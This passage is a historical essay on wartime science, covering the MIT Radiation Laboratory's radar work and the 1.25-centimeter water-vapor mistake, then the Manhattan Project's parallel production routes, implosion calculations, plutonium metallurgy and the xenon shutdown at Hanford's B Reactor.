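Growth made the laboratory harder to run. Purcell recalled that physicists at MIT and Bell Laboratories talked to one another so freely that both managements eventually required every letter to go through a single person at each institution. Purcell and his colleagues resented the rule and often got around it by telephone, though he conceded that it was probably necessary. Somebody proposed dividing the microwave work among several universities because the laboratory had become too large. The NDRC refused because it expected a divided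 laboratory to be less efficient and harder to secure and coordinate. It did move the work on jamming enemy radar to a separate laboratory at Harvard, which grew to about 800 people.

The Radiation Laboratory had 3,897 people on its payroll in August 1945, and about 6,200 worked there at one time or another. Published figures for its size range from 3,500 at its peak (Lincoln Laboratory) to "upwards of 4000" (APS), and Gross and Sampat give both "nearly 4,000" and "over 4,000". All of these are reasonable round numbers given the payroll count.

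The money figures differ more because they measure different things. The laboratory's own contracts came to about $107 million over five years, and its spending peaked at close to $4 million a month. Industry built about $1.5 billion worth of radar to the laboratory's designs. The US military bought more than $3 billion worth from all sources, plus $300 million of jamming equipment. The $1.5 billion is about half of the $3 billion, which fits the common claim that the laboratory designed about half of the radar in the war. Each dollar of the laboratory's contracts led to about $14 of hardware.

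The radars' effect is harder to measure. According to Lincoln Laboratory, German submarines sank 117 Allied ships in November 1942. In September and October of 1943 they sank nine, while aircraft with microwave radar destroyed 25 submarines. Over the same period the Allies also gained more escort ships and long-range aircraft, and their codebreakers got better at reading German naval messages, so radar was only part of the reason for the change.

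### Why the work went in steps

Gross and Sampat attribute radar's step-by-step progress to mature science, though the history of the TR box shows that the principles were more mature than the components. The physics of an echo is another reason progress came in steps. A pulse spreads out on its way to the target, and the echo spreads out again on its way back, so the echo's strength falls with the fourth power of the distance. Doubling a radar's range therefore takes a sixteenfold improvement in the rest of the set.

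No single invention was likely to provide a factor of sixteen, but smaller improvements multiply. Doubling the transmitter's power adds only 19 percent to the range. If other groups also halve the receiver's noise and the waveguide's losses, and double the share of the echo that the dish collects, the four changes together double the range. Different groups could make these improvements in parallel, and the designer of the next set could use whatever was ready. O'Neal built his test set this way, from parts that other groups were still developing.

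The laboratory developed its radar sets in successive generations, but did most of the work within each generation in parallel. Working in generations also made field experience more valuable, because complaints about one set could shape the next, whereas the bomb program had no earlier bombs to learn from.

The laboratory also moved to shorter wavelengths in steps. Going from 10 centimeters to 3 narrowed the beam of a one-meter dish from six degrees to less than two. The obvious next step, to about 1.25 centimeters, would narrow the beam to 0.7 degrees, but it was the only step that went badly wrong.

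### The 1.25-centimeter mistake

Magnetrons for the new band came from a sister laboratory at Columbia, and each operated at a slightly different wavelength. Groups working on the other components needed a common target, so Purcell, who led the work at MIT, went to a meeting at Columbia to choose one. Those present chose 1.25 centimeters because some of the tubes were already close to that and the figure was convenient. It is very nearly half an inch, so a quarter of a wavelength, a useful length in waveguide design, was about an eighth of an inch.

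Purcell's group had an experimental radar set on a roof at MIT and tested it against a water tower six miles away. In the spring, probably of 1943, they kept putting in better components, and each component performed as well as they had measured, but the radar's range got shorter. The New England air was becoming more humid as the weather warmed, and water vapor was absorbing the waves.

A water molecule can rotate only with certain fixed energies, and it strongly absorbs waves whose frequency matches the gap between two of those energies. One such gap corresponds to a wavelength of about 1.35 centimeters, and in air at normal pressure the absorption spreads widely enough to affect 1.25 centimeters as well. John Van Vleck, a Harvard theorist who also worked for the Radiation Laboratory, identified the two energies responsible.

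The absorption surprised the radar designers, but they could have foreseen it with the science of the time. "We should have known better", Purcell says in Sullivan's *Interview with Edward Mills Purcell* (1977), because one of Van Vleck's own papers would have warned them. In 1991 he was a little easier on himself. A physicist at Michigan had measured the infrared spectrum of water just before the war, and somebody who searched the results for a pair of energies with the right gap could have seen the danger, though not the exact wavelength. Purcell took the blame for the choice, which others had attributed to Rabi. In both accounts the necessary information already existed and the person best able to interpret it worked nearby, so a few weeks in the library would probably have prevented the mistake.

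After the discovery, the laboratories worked hard to measure what they had missed. At Columbia, Willis Lamb lined a room with copper, filled it with steam, and timed how long microwave pulses survived in it. Polykarp Kusch tried sending waves through 200 feet of coiled waveguide. Robert Dicke, in Purcell's group, had the most success, using a new instrument that he pointed at the sky at different angles.

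Purcell thought absorption by humid air did less damage than the common story of a finished but useless radar suggests. Absorption builds up with distance. If humid air removed 5 percent of a wave's power in each kilometer, an echo from two kilometers away would travel four kilometers in all and keep 81 percent of its strength, while an echo from 30 kilometers away would keep less than 5 percent. The transmitters in this band were too weak for long distances anyway, and the waves worked well at short range. Purcell's group built a set that could detect a mortar shell coming from 2,000 yards away, although it apparently never reached the front.

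Even so, the military was used to radars that worked in any weather, and it lost confidence in the whole band. Purcell estimated that a wavelength of 1.6 or 1.8 centimeters would have avoided the problem and kept most of the advantage. Charles Townes, who had been developing a radar for the original wavelength at Bell Laboratories, concluded that it wouldn't work.

### What the physicists took home

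Another problem with water vapor took even more effort. Over the sea, a shallow layer of moist air can trap microwaves and bend them around the curve of the Earth, so a radar sometimes detects objects far beyond the horizon. A large group studied this effect, and Harvard's Mark I, one of the first automatic computers, spent most of its time calculating the mathematical functions the group needed. The military was willing to keep paying for the research after the war, but in Purcell's opinion, the smart people dropped it.

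Every receiver produces random electrical noise, which can hide a faint echo. Dicke used what the laboratory had learned about weak signals to measure radiation much weaker than this noise. In his instrument, called a radiometer, a spinning disk repeatedly blocked the waveguide, so the receiver picked up radiation from the outside world and from the disk in turn. The receiver's own noise was the same in both cases, so any part of the output that rose and fell in time with the disk had to come from outside. With an early version, a lit cigarette at the end of the waveguide sent the needle off the scale. Dicke also pointed the instrument at empty sky and found that any radiation from space was fainter than that of an object about 20 degrees above absolute zero. He later forgot this result. In 1965 other physicists detected that radiation, at about 3 degrees, and recognized it as a remnant of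 the early universe.

The radiometer wasn't developed to meet a military requirement. Rabi gave Purcell's group what Purcell called "a hunting license" to follow good ideas even when their use wasn't obvious. This freedom was unusual in a laboratory working to military deadlines, and it probably depended on Rabi's standing.

The laboratory closed on December 31, 1945, and most of its staff went back to universities. At Rabi's urging, some stayed on the payroll to write up what they had learned in a series of 28 books, published between 1947 and 1951. The series includes a waveguide handbook and volumes on detecting signals in noise and on automatic control. MIT says the books were published partly because the material was valuable to science and engineering, and quotes a historian who also considers the series a political statement about America's role after the war. Parts of the series dated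 quickly, but other volumes were still on sale in 1991.

Purcell was supposed to be writing one of these books in December 1945 when he, Henry Torrey and Robert Pound detected nuclear magnetic resonance. Many atomic nuclei act like tiny magnets, and in a strong magnetic field they absorb radio waves of one precise frequency. The effect is very weak, and Purcell said the laboratory had taught them how to look for such a signal. They ran the experiment in a shed at Harvard because they could borrow a large enough magnet there. Felix Bloch, who had worked on radar jamming during the war, found the same effect independently at Stanford with Hansen, the waveguide lecturer, and Martin Packard. Chemists now use the effect to identify molecules, and hospitals use it in MRI scanners.

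Microwave spectroscopy, which studies molecules through the microwaves they absorb, grew even more directly out of radar. Gordy, in *Microwave Spectroscopy*, called the subject "practically nonexistent" before the war. Two physicists at Michigan had measured how ammonia absorbs microwaves in the 1930s, but their equipment was too crude to take the subject further. Gordy cites a bibliography that lists one paper before 1946, 27 in 1946 and 157 in 1951. Some of the 1946 papers probably reported research that wartime secrecy had held back, but the number of papers rose every year after that.

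Ohio State University describes the unexpected water line that ruined one radar band as a lucky accident for microwave spectroscopy, because it left universities with large amounts of advanced equipment that they could never have afforded. Ammonia absorbs strongly in the same band, so many physicists, including Townes, started there. In 1954 Townes's group at Columbia used ammonia to build the first maser, a microwave forerunner of the laser, which worked at a wavelength of about 1.25 centimeters.

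## How did the Manhattan Project save time on the problems it foresaw?

The Manhattan Project couldn't advance in generations as radar did, but by 1942 its leaders knew their main problem was producing uranium-235 or plutonium in quantity. They had several possible methods, none of which had yet produced a useful amount. To save time, they developed the methods side by side and started building factories before they had finished the research.

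### Five horses

On May 14, 1942, James Conant, who supervised the fission program for Bush, wrote a memo describing five ways to produce material for a bomb. Three would separate uranium-235: gaseous diffusion, which the British favored; a centrifuge, which spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope drifts outward; and the electromagnetic method, which sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field that bends the paths of the lighter ones more. The other two would make plutonium in piles, one with graphite as the moderator and one with heavy water, which contains a heavier isotope of hydrogen.

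Conant thought all five methods of producing fissile material were about equally likely to succeed. He expected some to take six months or a year longer than others, but couldn't tell which. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes his warning that anyone who discarded a method now might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Taking all five to production would cost about $500 million. According to the physicist Henry Smyth, whose official account Atomic Archive reproduces, Conant thought there was virtually no limit to what the country should spend if the bomb would decide the war, but nobody knew how powerful it would be.

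The program's leaders met on May 23, found no favorite among the methods, and recommended pursuing all of them. They guessed that six bombs might be ready by July 1944, according to the Nuclear Museum.

They were right not to commit to one method, because expert rankings kept changing. That autumn the committee in charge of the research considered backing only Lawrence's electromagnetic method, until Conant talked it out of the idea. On November 14 the same committee ranked gaseous diffusion below both the electromagnetic plant and the first production pile. Within a month, a review group under Warren Lewis of MIT had ranked diffusion first and doubted that Lawrence's method could make a useful amount of uranium. The material for the Hiroshima bomb eventually came from combining diffusion with the electromagnetic method.

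The centrifuge was the first method the project dropped. Many scientists had considered it the best hope, and it had received much of the early money. But a useful output would have taken tens of thousands of machines, and parts of Westinghouse's test model kept failing because of vibration. In late October Conant called it the "weakest horse", according to the Nuclear Museum, and on November 12, 1942, the project's Military Policy Committee canceled it despite its supporters' protests. The method itself was sound, and Scherer notes that it later became the preferred choice of low-income countries.

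The project kept a heavy-water route open in case graphite failed as a moderator. Heavy water is a better moderator than graphite, but in early 1942 the only available supply was 165 liters that the British had smuggled out of France, far less than a plutonium plant would need. In December 1942 Roosevelt approved factories to make heavy water. Gross and Sampat don't give an exact date for when the project abandoned the route, but they place it soon after the spring of 1943.

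### Building before the answers came in

On October 5, 1942, less than three weeks after taking command, Groves visited the Chicago laboratory where Fermi was preparing the first nuclear reactor. He asked the physicists how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb would need. As an engineer, he expected an error of 25 or 50 percent. They told him their estimate was correct to within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must prepare for between ten and a thousand guests.

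Groves didn't wait for a more precise figure. According to OSTI's *reactor design*, he gave the laboratory a week to decide on its plans for piles because he thought even wrong decisions were better than none. When choosing between two methods, "one of which was good and the other promising", his rule was to build both. Groves had already used concurrency on other projects, but Lenfle considers the Manhattan Project the first to extend it to basic research.

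In November the Military Policy Committee decided to take gaseous diffusion, the pile and the electromagnetic method straight to full-scale plants. Diffusion was the biggest gamble because it needed a barrier with millions of submicroscopic holes per square inch that could also resist a corrosive gas. Nobody had made a satisfactory barrier, and experts seriously doubted that anyone could make enough of it before the war ended. Columbia researchers had not yet separated any uranium-235 by diffusion. Bush nevertheless proposed a 4,600-stage plant in his *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), while a ten-stage test plant was still under construction.

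Groves wanted DuPont, the chemical company, for the plutonium plant. Its managers thought that mass production by 1945 was possible under the best circumstances but unlikely. The work also carried risks that no company could sensibly accept. Bush's report mentions a very slight chance of an accident that would destroy all life over a large area, and possible injury claims many years later. Bush asked Roosevelt to have the government carry the whole risk, which gave companies one less reason to hold back.

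On December 1, 1942, Groves told DuPont to start design and construction, one day before Fermi's team produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

### From half a watt to a factory

Fermi's pile contained 400 tons of graphite, 50 tons of uranium oxide and six tons of uranium metal. Most of the physicists involved had believed since early 1942 that such a pile would work. They would have learned fastest by building one immediately, but according to Atomic Archive's copy of Smyth's account, they had to wait nearly nine months for materials. At the end of 1941, only a few grains of good uranium metal existed. Westinghouse made the metal from a salt prepared in sunlight, at about $1,000 a pound. By November 1942, a different salt and a larger plant had cut the price to $22 a pound, and a group at Iowa State College had made more than a ton by a simpler process. Earlier orders to the chemical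 industry might have shortened the wait, but more physicists in Chicago couldn't have.

The pile ran at half a watt on December 2 and at 200 watts ten days later. It proved that a chain reaction could sustain itself in natural uranium, but it had far too little power to produce useful amounts of plutonium. Smyth calculated that making a kilogram of plutonium a day would take 500,000 to 1,500,000 kilowatts, or 2.5 to 7.5 million times the pile's power. He estimated that at 200 watts the pile would need at least 70,000 years to make enough for one bomb. The estimate is loose, because Smyth allowed a hundredfold range for the amount of plutonium in a bomb, and the lowest figures in his ranges give about 7,000 years. Either way, production needed a different kind of machine, with a cooling system, heavy shielding, and a chemical plant to extract plutonium from intensely radioactive uranium.

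Fermi's experiment helped DuPont choose the cooling system. In late 1942 the company's engineers ranked four coolants, with helium first and ordinary water last, according to Gosling. Water absorbs neutrons, so it works only in a pile with neutrons to spare. Fermi's results gave a higher *k* than anyone had expected, which made water practical. DuPont also feared that the compressors for helium would arrive too late, and by the end of February 1943 its engineers had reluctantly accepted a water-cooled design.

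Before any pile had run, chemists had also used cyclotrons to make samples of plutonium and worked out how to separate it from uranium. By the end of 1942 they had about 500 micrograms, not enough to make the head of a pin.

DuPont built a pilot pile for plutonium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, while it designed the full-scale plant at Hanford, Washington. The first plutonium from the pilot pile reached Los Alamos in April 1944. If DuPont had waited for that plutonium before designing the Hanford plant, work at Hanford would have started about 16 months later. Gosling writes that the project eliminated the pilot-plant stage, but this is too simple for plutonium, since DuPont did build a pilot pile.

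Concurrency also caused delays. Gosling blames the missing pilot stage for repeated shutdowns and lengthy troubleshooting during trial runs. By the spring of 1944, the project had missed all its original delivery schedules. But a factory that starts a year early can still finish sooner, even if it loses several months to repairs.

### The Army takes over

The OSRD was set up to fund research and had no experience building factories on this scale. Bush had planned since December 1941 to hand construction to the Army, whose Corps of Engineers had the expertise and could keep the work secret. Roosevelt approved the arrangement in June 1942.

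Colonel James Marshall established the Manhattan Engineer District in August, but he put off buying the Tennessee site that the scientists wanted, and the project struggled to get scarce materials. Groves, who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, took charge on September 17. Within two days he had moved to buy the site and obtained a higher priority rating for materials.

The project's priority rating was as important as its budget. In December Bush warned that without the highest priorities, delays might make the project not worth continuing as a wartime effort. But he and Conant had acknowledged in June that a fast program would take scientists and critical materials from other war work. So some of the time saved on the bomb was probably lost elsewhere, though nobody has a figure for how much.

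The handover to the Army was gradual. For more than ten months, the OSRD ran the research while the Army bought land and hired companies. The Army took over the research contracts on May 1, 1943, but Bush and Conant kept a say through the Military Policy Committee. Secrecy also helped Groves by letting him spend money without the usual political arguments, as long as the White House supported him.

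### What the money shows

Bush's December report estimated the cost of the whole program at about $400 million, although Gosling gives the figure as $500 million. In June, Bush had hoped to be down to one or two methods within six months, but he still had three. The estimated amount of material needed per bomb had also risen, which meant larger plants. Bush admitted that nobody could estimate the total cost even approximately.

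The government eventually spent about $2.2 billion, more than five times Bush's estimate. His schedule was much more accurate. He saw "a good chance" that bomb production would begin by the middle of 1945, and the Trinity test took place on July 16 of that year.

At its peak the project employed about 125,000 people, more than thirty times as many as the Radiation Laboratory. About 80 percent of the money went to the production sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford, but that share is a poor measure of how much science the project needed.

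The 4 percent that went to Los Alamos came to about $80 million in under two and a half years. Los Alamos spent faster than the Radiation Laboratory, although some of the money went toward building a town. The 4 percent also leaves out the research at Columbia, Berkeley and Chicago, and whatever engineers had to learn inside the plants. When construction of the plutonium plant began, chemists in Chicago were still studying twelve ways to extract plutonium.

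Some of the factory spending resulted from missing knowledge. If physicists had known in 1942 which method would be fastest, the government could have built fewer plants.

### When it pays to run several routes

The bomb project became a standard example for economists at RAND, a research organization that advised the US Air Force. One of them, Richard Nelson, asked how many competing projects a buyer should run in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), and he published a simple numerical example in 1961.

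In that example, which Scherer reproduces, the Air Force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. It has a 40 percent chance of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months of development. Otherwise it is a poor design, which will also work eventually but needs another $100 million and 50 months. If the Air Force tests *n* prototypes at once, it develops a good one if there is one. The chance of having a fighter within 40 months is therefore 1 − 0.6ⁿ, the chance that at least one prototype is good.

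| Strategy | Chance of a fighter within 40 months | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 40% | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | 64% | $88 million | 51 months |
| Three at once | 78% | $91 million | 46 months |
| Four at once | 87% | $96 million | 44 months |
| Up to three, one after another | 40% | $80 million | 66 months |

A second prototype saves more than it costs, because it often keeps the Air Force from developing a poor design. Each further prototype saves less time than the one before. The best number of prototypes is three if each month of delay costs $1 million, and five if it costs $5 million.

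The last row comes from Scherer, who objects that Nelson left out the strategy of testing one design at a time and starting again after a failure. This is the cheapest strategy but also the slowest, so it suits people who aren't in a hurry. Scherer sees it in much small-scale university research.

Nelson recommends parallel projects most clearly when prototypes cost little compared with the finished system. Groves went well beyond that and paid for several complete factories. This made sense only if getting the bomb sooner was worth an enormous amount, as Conant had recognized in May 1942.

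The percentages in the table also hold only if the designs succeed or fail independently, and real designs often share a weakness. If there is a 30 percent chance of a problem that would ruin every design, no number of designs can raise the chance of success above 70 percent.

Lenfle has a different objection. Nelson and later theorists treat parallel routes as a race in which the manager eventually picks a winner. The Manhattan Project worked like that until mid-1944, when none of the uranium plants was producing sufficiently enriched uranium. In June Oppenheimer suggested adding liquid thermal diffusion, in which a uranium compound fills the gap between a hot pipe and a cold one, and the lighter isotope collects near the hot wall. The Uranium Committee had considered and rejected this method in 1940, but the physicist Philip Abelson had kept working on it for the Navy.

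Thermal diffusion could enrich uranium only slightly, but even that gave the other plants a better starting material. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of Abelson's experimental plant. By April 1945 the project had settled on the best sequence, with thermal diffusion first, then gaseous diffusion, then the electromagnetic plant. The methods could be combined because each took in uranium and turned out richer uranium. Lenfle thinks combining them "very probably saved the uranium path to the bomb", but this is hard to check without knowing how long the other two plants would have taken on their own.

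Whether the routes compete or combine, someone must first be able to name them. Physicists could name routes to isotope separation because every method had to exploit the same small difference in weight, and they knew several ways to exploit it. Even the late addition was an idea from 1940. The OSRD could similarly name two ways to get penicillin, by growing it in mold or by synthesizing it. When nobody can name the routes, a director can't divide them among separate teams. The alternative is mostly serial work. *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty* calls it trial and error learning, in which a team changes its methods and goals as new information comes in.

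A list of possible routes to a goal can help even with a problem that nobody expected, if one of the routes happens to avoid it. In 1944 Los Alamos found that its preferred design, which fired one piece of material into another like a gun, would not work with plutonium. The laboratory could switch to implosion because Oppenheimer's group had discussed the idea at Berkeley in July 1942, and a small team at Los Alamos had been working on it as a backup.

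## Which new scientific problems did the Manhattan Project meet and solve on the way?

The project switched to implosion in the summer of 1944 after a measurement that nobody could have made a year earlier, because the material didn't exist yet. Other problems also appeared only once the project had real plutonium, a full-size reactor and a bomb design too complicated to calculate by hand. Its scientists found usable answers to all of them before the war ended, the fastest in about a day and the slowest in about two years. Some answers were work-arounds, and a fuller understanding came only after the war.

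### Plutonium that split on its own

In a gun-type bomb, a stray neutron can start the chain reaction before the two pieces of material are fully together. The pieces then heat up and fly apart before most of the material has split, which physicists call predetonation. In 1943 they worried mainly about impurities, because the particles that plutonium gives off can knock neutrons out of light elements mixed with it. Chemists therefore had to purify plutonium to a standard that Martz, Freibert and Clark (2021), in *The Taming of Plutonium*, call "almost unheard-of", and by the summer of 1944 they had nearly reached it.

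Purification can't remove the neutrons from spontaneous fission, in which a nucleus splits without a neutron hitting it. Frisch and Peierls had raised this danger for uranium in 1940, but the rate varies greatly between isotopes, so it has to be measured for each one. The first plutonium was made in cyclotrons, in tiny amounts, and was nearly all plutonium-239. Plutonium in a reactor is exposed to far more neutrons, and some of it absorbs one without splitting and becomes plutonium-240.

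Segrè's group studied the plutonium samples that arrived from the pilot pile in April 1944. Morgan (2021) reports in *The Origins of Blast Loaded Vessels* that they contained plutonium-240 and split spontaneously much more often than earlier samples. In *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, the laboratory's historian, Carr (2021), dates the first doubts about the plutonium gun to that spring and the confirmation to July. The diagnosis therefore took about three months from the arrival of the samples.

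Removing the plutonium-240 was impractical because it would have required another, more difficult isotope-separation industry. The two plutonium isotopes differ by only one neutron, while the two uranium isotopes differ by three. The uranium gun still looked reliable, but the project expected to have enough uranium-235 for only one bomb by the summer of 1945, and enough plutonium for several. The physicist Norman Ramsey warned in a laboratory memo that bombs available so rarely would probably have little military effect. Abandoning plutonium would also have wasted the plant at Hanford.

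On July 20, Oppenheimer told the laboratory's administrative board to give implosion "all possible priority" without neglecting anything essential to the uranium gun. Two new divisions formally began work on August 14, one under Robert Bacher to study the physics of the implosion bomb and one under George Kistiakowsky to develop the explosives. The Trinity test succeeded eleven months later.

Eleven months understates how long implosion took to develop, because the work was already well under way. Seth Neddermeyer had been running small experiments at Los Alamos since the laboratory's first year. In the autumn of 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann visited, saw Neddermeyer's results, and argued that implosion might need less fissile material than a gun-type bomb. For that reason, the laboratory's leaders were taking implosion seriously by early 1944. When Segrè confirmed the problem with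 plutonium, the laboratory's theorists had been running implosion calculations for about three months.

### How to calculate an implosion

In an implosion, explosives drive a shock wave inward through the material. A shock wave is a jump in pressure that travels faster than sound and almost instantly changes the density and temperature of the material it passes through. To choose a design, the theorists had to predict how such a wave would move and what it would do to the material. The equations were not new, but they have exact solutions only in a few special cases (Morgan and Archer, 2021, *On the origins of Lagrangian hydrodynamic methods*).

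Much of the older knowledge came from research on ordinary bombs. Hans Bethe had written a report for the OSRD in May 1942 on the conditions under which shock waves exist, and von Neumann had written several on explosions. In Britain, William Penney had studied blast damage during the German bombing of London, and Geoffrey Taylor had long been an expert on shock waves. Peierls had also worked on blast. Because of this experience, the theorists at Los Alamos were ready to start solving the equations numerically by early 1944.

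The numerical approach divides the material into thin layers. From each layer's position and pressure, a person or machine calculates where the pressure differences will push the layers a tiny fraction of a second later, then repeats the calculation from the new positions. Von Neumann devised such a scheme after visiting Los Alamos in the autumn of 1943. Peierls had tried a similar one in Britain on blast waves in air, and in February 1944 he described it at Los Alamos, where the theorists had been looking for formulas. Oppenheimer wrote to Groves that he was "not satisfied with the adequacy of the methods now in use".

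The time steps in the calculation can't be longer than sound takes to travel from one point to the next, or the errors grow until the results are meaningless. In air, with points one meter apart, the limit is about three thousandths of a second. Peierls discovered this rule by trial and error, and the staff at Los Alamos named it after him. Richard Courant, Kurt Friedrichs and Hans Lewy had already published it in 1928, and von Neumann knew their result. Like the radar designers who chose 1.25 centimeters, Peierls had missed a published paper, but this time the oversight did little harm.

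The shock front was also hard to calculate. In air, a strong shock front is less than a thousandth of a millimeter thick, so it always falls between two points of the calculation. Von Neumann's first method ignored the front, and the layers behind it began to oscillate in the calculation. He argued that these oscillations represented the heat that a shock produces. Others disagreed, and the question was still being debated in 1945, when Peierls wrote a report on it.

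Peierls and an assistant, Tony Skyrme, took a different approach, now called shock fitting. They calculated the smooth flow on each side of the shock front separately, then joined the two sides with nineteenth-century equations for how pressure and density jump across a shock. This was accurate but complicated. The laboratory's machines couldn't do the joining, so people did it by hand and fed the results back into the machines.

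Peierls suggested a simpler method in a letter to von Neumann on March 28, 1944. Real air has a little viscosity, or internal friction, which gives a shock front its very small thickness. Peierls proposed doing the calculation "artificially, assuming a viscosity very much larger than the actual". The front then spreads across several points, and the ordinary equations apply to it without special treatment. As long as the smeared front stays thin compared with everything else in the problem, the rest of the answer hardly changes.

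Nobody turned this into a working method during the war. The mathematician Robert Richtmyer did so in 1948 and published a version with von Neumann in 1950. Their paper doesn't discuss the earlier work by Peierls and Skyrme, whose reports and letters stayed secret for decades. Morgan and Archer, who work at Los Alamos, wrote their history partly to correct this omission. They reproduce Peierls's letter, so the evidence for the date is strong. Artificial viscosity later became central to the computer simulation of fluids, but the implosion bomb didn't need it because the laboratory used shock fitting and a lot of hand calculation.

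### People and punched cards

In 1943 a "computer" was usually a person. *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021) describes how Los Alamos recruited about a dozen that spring, many of them scientists' wives with training in mathematics or science. The group eventually grew to 25, about half of them from the Women's Army Corps. Mary Frankel, a mathematician and the group's first supervisor, broke each problem into single operations, such as one addition or one multiplication, so that several people with desk calculators could work on it at once. Most problems took no more than a few days.

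By the autumn of 1943 the group was struggling to calculate how neutrons would behave in the oddly shaped pieces of a gun-type bomb. The laboratory's procurement officer, Dana Mitchell, knew of a possible solution from Columbia University, where the astronomer Wallace Eckert used IBM punched-card machines, built for business accounts, to calculate the motion of the moon. The Army was already using similar machines for artillery tables. Los Alamos ordered a set, which arrived on April 4, 1944, according to *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021). By then implosion had become more urgent, so the laboratory used the machines for that instead.

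Because of secrecy, IBM could not send anyone to install the machines, so the physicists Richard Feynman, Stanley Frankel and Eldred Nelson assembled them from wiring diagrams. Programming the machines meant rewiring their control panels, and Naomi Livesay, a mathematician, was the only person at Los Alamos with formal training in this. When she arrived in February, the job she had come for no longer existed. The laboratory was lucky to have her, because few people anywhere had used these machines for science.

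In March, before the delivery, the physicists tested the program by having human computers imitate the machines. Each person did one operation and passed the result along on a card, and the group matched the speed expected of the machines. After the delivery, Feynman arranged a race between the people and the machines. They were nearly even for two days, until the people got tired.

Each pass of the cards through the machines took about a dozen operations and moved the calculation forward by one time step. The time steps had to be done in order because each one started from the result of the one before. Lewis writes that the first implosion problem took three months. Archer writes that it was finished in May, which would mean it took less than two months.

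The operators were mostly young soldiers with technical backgrounds, and at first nobody told them what the numbers were for. In early 1945 Feynman got permission to tell them. They then noticed that most of the machines stood idle while a set of cards went around the room, and began running two or three problems at once with cards of different colors. They had been finishing less than one problem a month, but between April and July they finished 12. Each problem took about three weeks if they usually ran two together.

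Feynman credited the change to morale. Better machines probably helped too. IBM had built Los Alamos special ones that could divide, and these had been in use since November. But the operators were still completing very little in March, so the new machines can't be the whole explanation.

Adding computing capacity elsewhere achieved much less. In May 1945 IBM opened a laboratory at Columbia to help calculate the radiation from a bomb. It completed two time steps a day and mailed the results to New Mexico. The project eventually stopped this work because theorists could get answers faster with formulas.

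According to Lewis, the calculations helped the laboratory reject its first implosion design and choose the one it tested. Lewis also notes that computing wasn't the only reason the test succeeded. From late 1944 into the spring of 1945, hundreds of experiments with explosives gave the laboratory an independent way to judge the designs.

### A metal with too many densities

Plutonium had been discovered only two years before Los Alamos opened. Chemists knew how fast it decayed and roughly how readily it split, but little about it as a metal. They didn't know its density, its melting point or whether it would keep its shape. Designers needed these facts and could get them only by experimenting on the metal.

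The project first had to settle an argument over who should handle the final purification and metallurgy of plutonium. Most of the experts were in Berkeley and Chicago, but in May 1943 a review committee under Warren Lewis of MIT assigned the work to Los Alamos. Moving the staff there took the rest of the year. In the meantime, Chicago chemists practiced on specks weighing a few millionths of a gram.

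Measurements of plutonium's density varied too widely to make sense. In late 1943 one sample had a density of 13 grams per cubic centimeter, and by the following spring others exceeded 22, a bigger difference than that between lead and gold. In March 1944 chemists made the first piece of plutonium metal large enough to see without magnification, and three weeks later they made one of about half a gram. Measurements of larger samples began to cluster around two values, one about 30 percent higher than the other. The denser samples were hard and brittle, and the lighter ones were soft.

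The explanation was that solid plutonium comes in several forms. Many elements can arrange their atoms in more than one way, as carbon does in graphite and diamond, and metallurgists call each arrangement a phase. A metal often changes phase at a particular temperature, and usually expands or contracts suddenly when it does. Metallurgists can therefore detect phases by heating a sample slowly and measuring its length. The project's metallurgists adapted this standard technique to very small pieces.

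In June 1944 a Manhattan Project metallurgist demonstrated a phase change in plutonium, which proved that it had at least two phases. Within weeks the metallurgists had evidence of two more. By early 1945 they had used a better instrument to show five, one of which shrinks when heated. Plutonium has six phases at ordinary pressure, so they missed only one. The densities they reported, from less than a gram of metal, are within 0.1 grams per cubic centimeter of the values accepted today.

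Knowing the phases explained the conflicting measurements but left a practical problem, because a metal that changes phase can also change shape. The end of the plutonium gun had removed the original reason for extreme purity. Martz and colleagues describe a memo of August 4, 1944, in which Cyril Smith, who led the metallurgists, warned the chemists not to relax the purity limits too far. Small amounts of some impurities could change which phase a sample settled into, and Smith expected this to require stricter limits than those that remained after the gun was abandoned.

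This sensitivity to impurities also suggested a solution, since adding one deliberately might hold the metal in a convenient phase. By October, Smith's group had begun a systematic search for suitable alloys, and it eventually chose gallium, which keeps one of the soft phases stable. According to Chadwick's foreword to the anniversary collection on Los Alamos, gallium was first suggested only a few months before the Trinity test. The metallurgists had little time to study why the alloy worked, and plutonium has remained an active field of research since.

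Measured from January 1944 to June 1945, the work took about 17 months. It drew less on earlier research into its specific subject than work on the other problems did. Chadwick observes that British scientists had preceded the Americans in nearly every other area, including explosives, but not in plutonium. The metallurgists could still use general methods, such as studying crystals with X-rays, and their practice with uranium as a substitute. They mostly lacked metal. A few micrograms weren't enough to settle its density, and the first gram-scale samples came less than four months before the metallurgists had evidence of several phases.

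### The reactor that shut itself down

Construction of the B Reactor at Hanford began in October 1943, and DuPont loaded its fuel on September 13, 1944, according to a Department of Energy fact sheet (2020). The reactor started up around midnight on September 26 and ran well at first. Then its power began to fall, even though the operators kept withdrawing the control rods, which absorb neutrons. By the following evening it had shut down. Some hours later it restarted on its own, and the cycle seemed likely to repeat.

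When uranium splits, the fragments include iodine-135. Half of it decays within seven hours into xenon-135, a gas whose nuclei absorb neutrons more strongly than any others known. As the reactor ran, xenon built up until too few neutrons were left to keep the chain reaction going. After the shutdown, the xenon decayed too, halving about every nine hours, and the reaction could start again.

Crawford Greenewalt, DuPont's technical director for the plutonium work, stayed up that night plotting the loss of power and recognized the pattern of radioactive decay. Dale Babcock, a DuPont chemist, described the next steps in the Nuclear Museum's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)*. The physicist John Wheeler picked three pairs of isotopes, each a parent and its decay product, whose timing might fit the data. Three small teams each calculated what one pair would do. Babcock's team worked on iodine and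 xenon so slowly that Wheeler finished the calculation for it. Fermi solved the problem independently, according to *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a nuclear pile*. Greenewalt went to bed at two or three in the morning, and the cause was known by the time he woke.

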